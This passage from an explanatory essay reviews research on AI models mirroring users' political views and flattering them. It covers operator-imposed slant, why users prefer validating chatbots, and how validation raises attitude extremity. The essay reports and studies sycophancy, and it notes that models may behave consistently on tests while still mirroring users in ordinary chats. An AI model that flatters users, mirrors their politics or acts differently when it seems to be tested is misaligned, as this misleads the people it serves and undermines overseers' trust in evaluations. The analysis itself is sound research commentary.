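An operator can remove mirroring by instructing the model to defend the operator's own position. In the earlier example, a model's usual answer on immigration scored −1, and mirroring moved it 4 points toward each user. If a party that campaigns for closed borders tells the model to defend a position of +5, both users get the same answer. A test that measured only the gap between users would give this the same score as giving everyone the usual −1. But both answers are now 6 points from the model's usual position, compared with 4 under mirroring, and the progressive's answer is 10 points to the right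 of the mirrored one. Fu and colleagues' test of assigned roles suggests that a milder instruction might not even close the gap.

Blinding and consistency training don't remove an operator's slant either. If the blinded copy has the same system prompt as the original, it will follow the same operator. If a developer collects the plain answers for consistency training under that prompt, training will reinforce the operator's slant for everyone. The developer could also vary the system prompt, but a model that learned to ignore operators altogether would be useless to a debating society that openly wants one side of an argument.

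Stopping a model from consulting its owner's views does not stop it from agreeing with the user who tagged it. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to adopt Musk's beliefs, but Grok needed a separate instruction for users who demanded partisan answers.

If strangers rate chats instead of the users who had them, a model may mirror users less but pick up the strangers' political lean. If all the training against mirroring looks like multiple-choice tests, the model may learn to be consistent on tests but still mirror people in ordinary conversation. Developers would need to check the remedy on natural messages that don't look like part of a test.

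### Why users may not welcome the change

People often like the behaviour that these remedies remove. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

Participants who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about a point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer that reduces sycophancy may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that most people given a choice of AI response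 styles preferred a sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

Removing political mirroring may have smaller drawbacks than these results suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. A model can stop mirroring by giving conservatives the same answer about immigration that it gives everyone else, without telling them they are wrong.

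In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots affect political views. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and that a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate participants' views and others to challenge them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. Yet participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so users' complaints about bias would be a poor guide to which model needs fixing.

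The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This suggests that a chatbot might avoid much of the increase in extremity and keep much of the enjoyment if it acknowledged why the conservative is worried about the clinic, then gave the same balanced evidence it would give the progressive.

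Changing only a model's tone would not make its mirroring less influential. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement affected people's judgement about equally whether the reply was warm or machine-like. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that a neutral tone can even make mirroring more convincing. In their experiment, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either adapted its arguments to their opinion or consistently gave both sides, and either praised them or stayed neutral.

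| Tone | Authenticity when adapting | Authenticity when giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting seemed less authentic to participants when it came with praise, but more authentic without it. The differences are modest, and other topics might give different results. Still, if a company removes flattery and leaves the mirroring, it may also remove the sign that would have made users suspicious. Participants only partly noticed the adaptation. On a seven-point scale of how much the chatbot adjusted to them, they rated the adapting chatbot 4.58 and the consistent one 4.01.

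Giving both sides also provoked more reactance, which combines irritation with a tendency to look for flaws in the replies (2.75, against 2.09 for the adapting chatbot). People who find a balanced answer annoying may stop reading before they reach the other side's evidence. But most participants' attitudes to driverless cars changed little or not at all in these chats, which averaged about six minutes.

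### When knowing the user helps

Removing everything a model knows about its user would also remove useful information. Kelley and Riedl found that the effect of a user profile depended on the model's role. When people asked for personal advice, the profile made models more emotionally supportive but also more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. The judge found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8% of pairs. On questions about who was to blame for a conflict, the profile had no consistent effect on framing or blame. It made models more accommodating in debates but didn't systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

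A fruit farmer who asks how lower immigration would affect her could benefit from a model that knows her occupation. The model could point out that her harvest depends on seasonal workers, which a model blinded to her occupation would have no reason to mention. This isn't mirroring, because the extra information concerns her circumstances and may contradict her politics. The model should give the same warning to a farmer with progressive views.

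In a debate, personal information about the opponent can do harm. Kelley and Riedl had one Qwen model defend a position against ten rounds of objections. Giving the model a profile of its opponent didn't significantly increase how often it abandoned its position, but objections that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. Some of these changes of mind may have been reasonable, because a personal story can contain evidence. The opponents were simulated, and their profiles contained no political information.

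An operator could give the model a user's personal details when the user wants advice and withhold them when the user wants to argue, but a single conversation can include both. A farmer may ask what a policy would mean for her business, dislike the answer and start defending the policy, with details about her farm already in the model's context.
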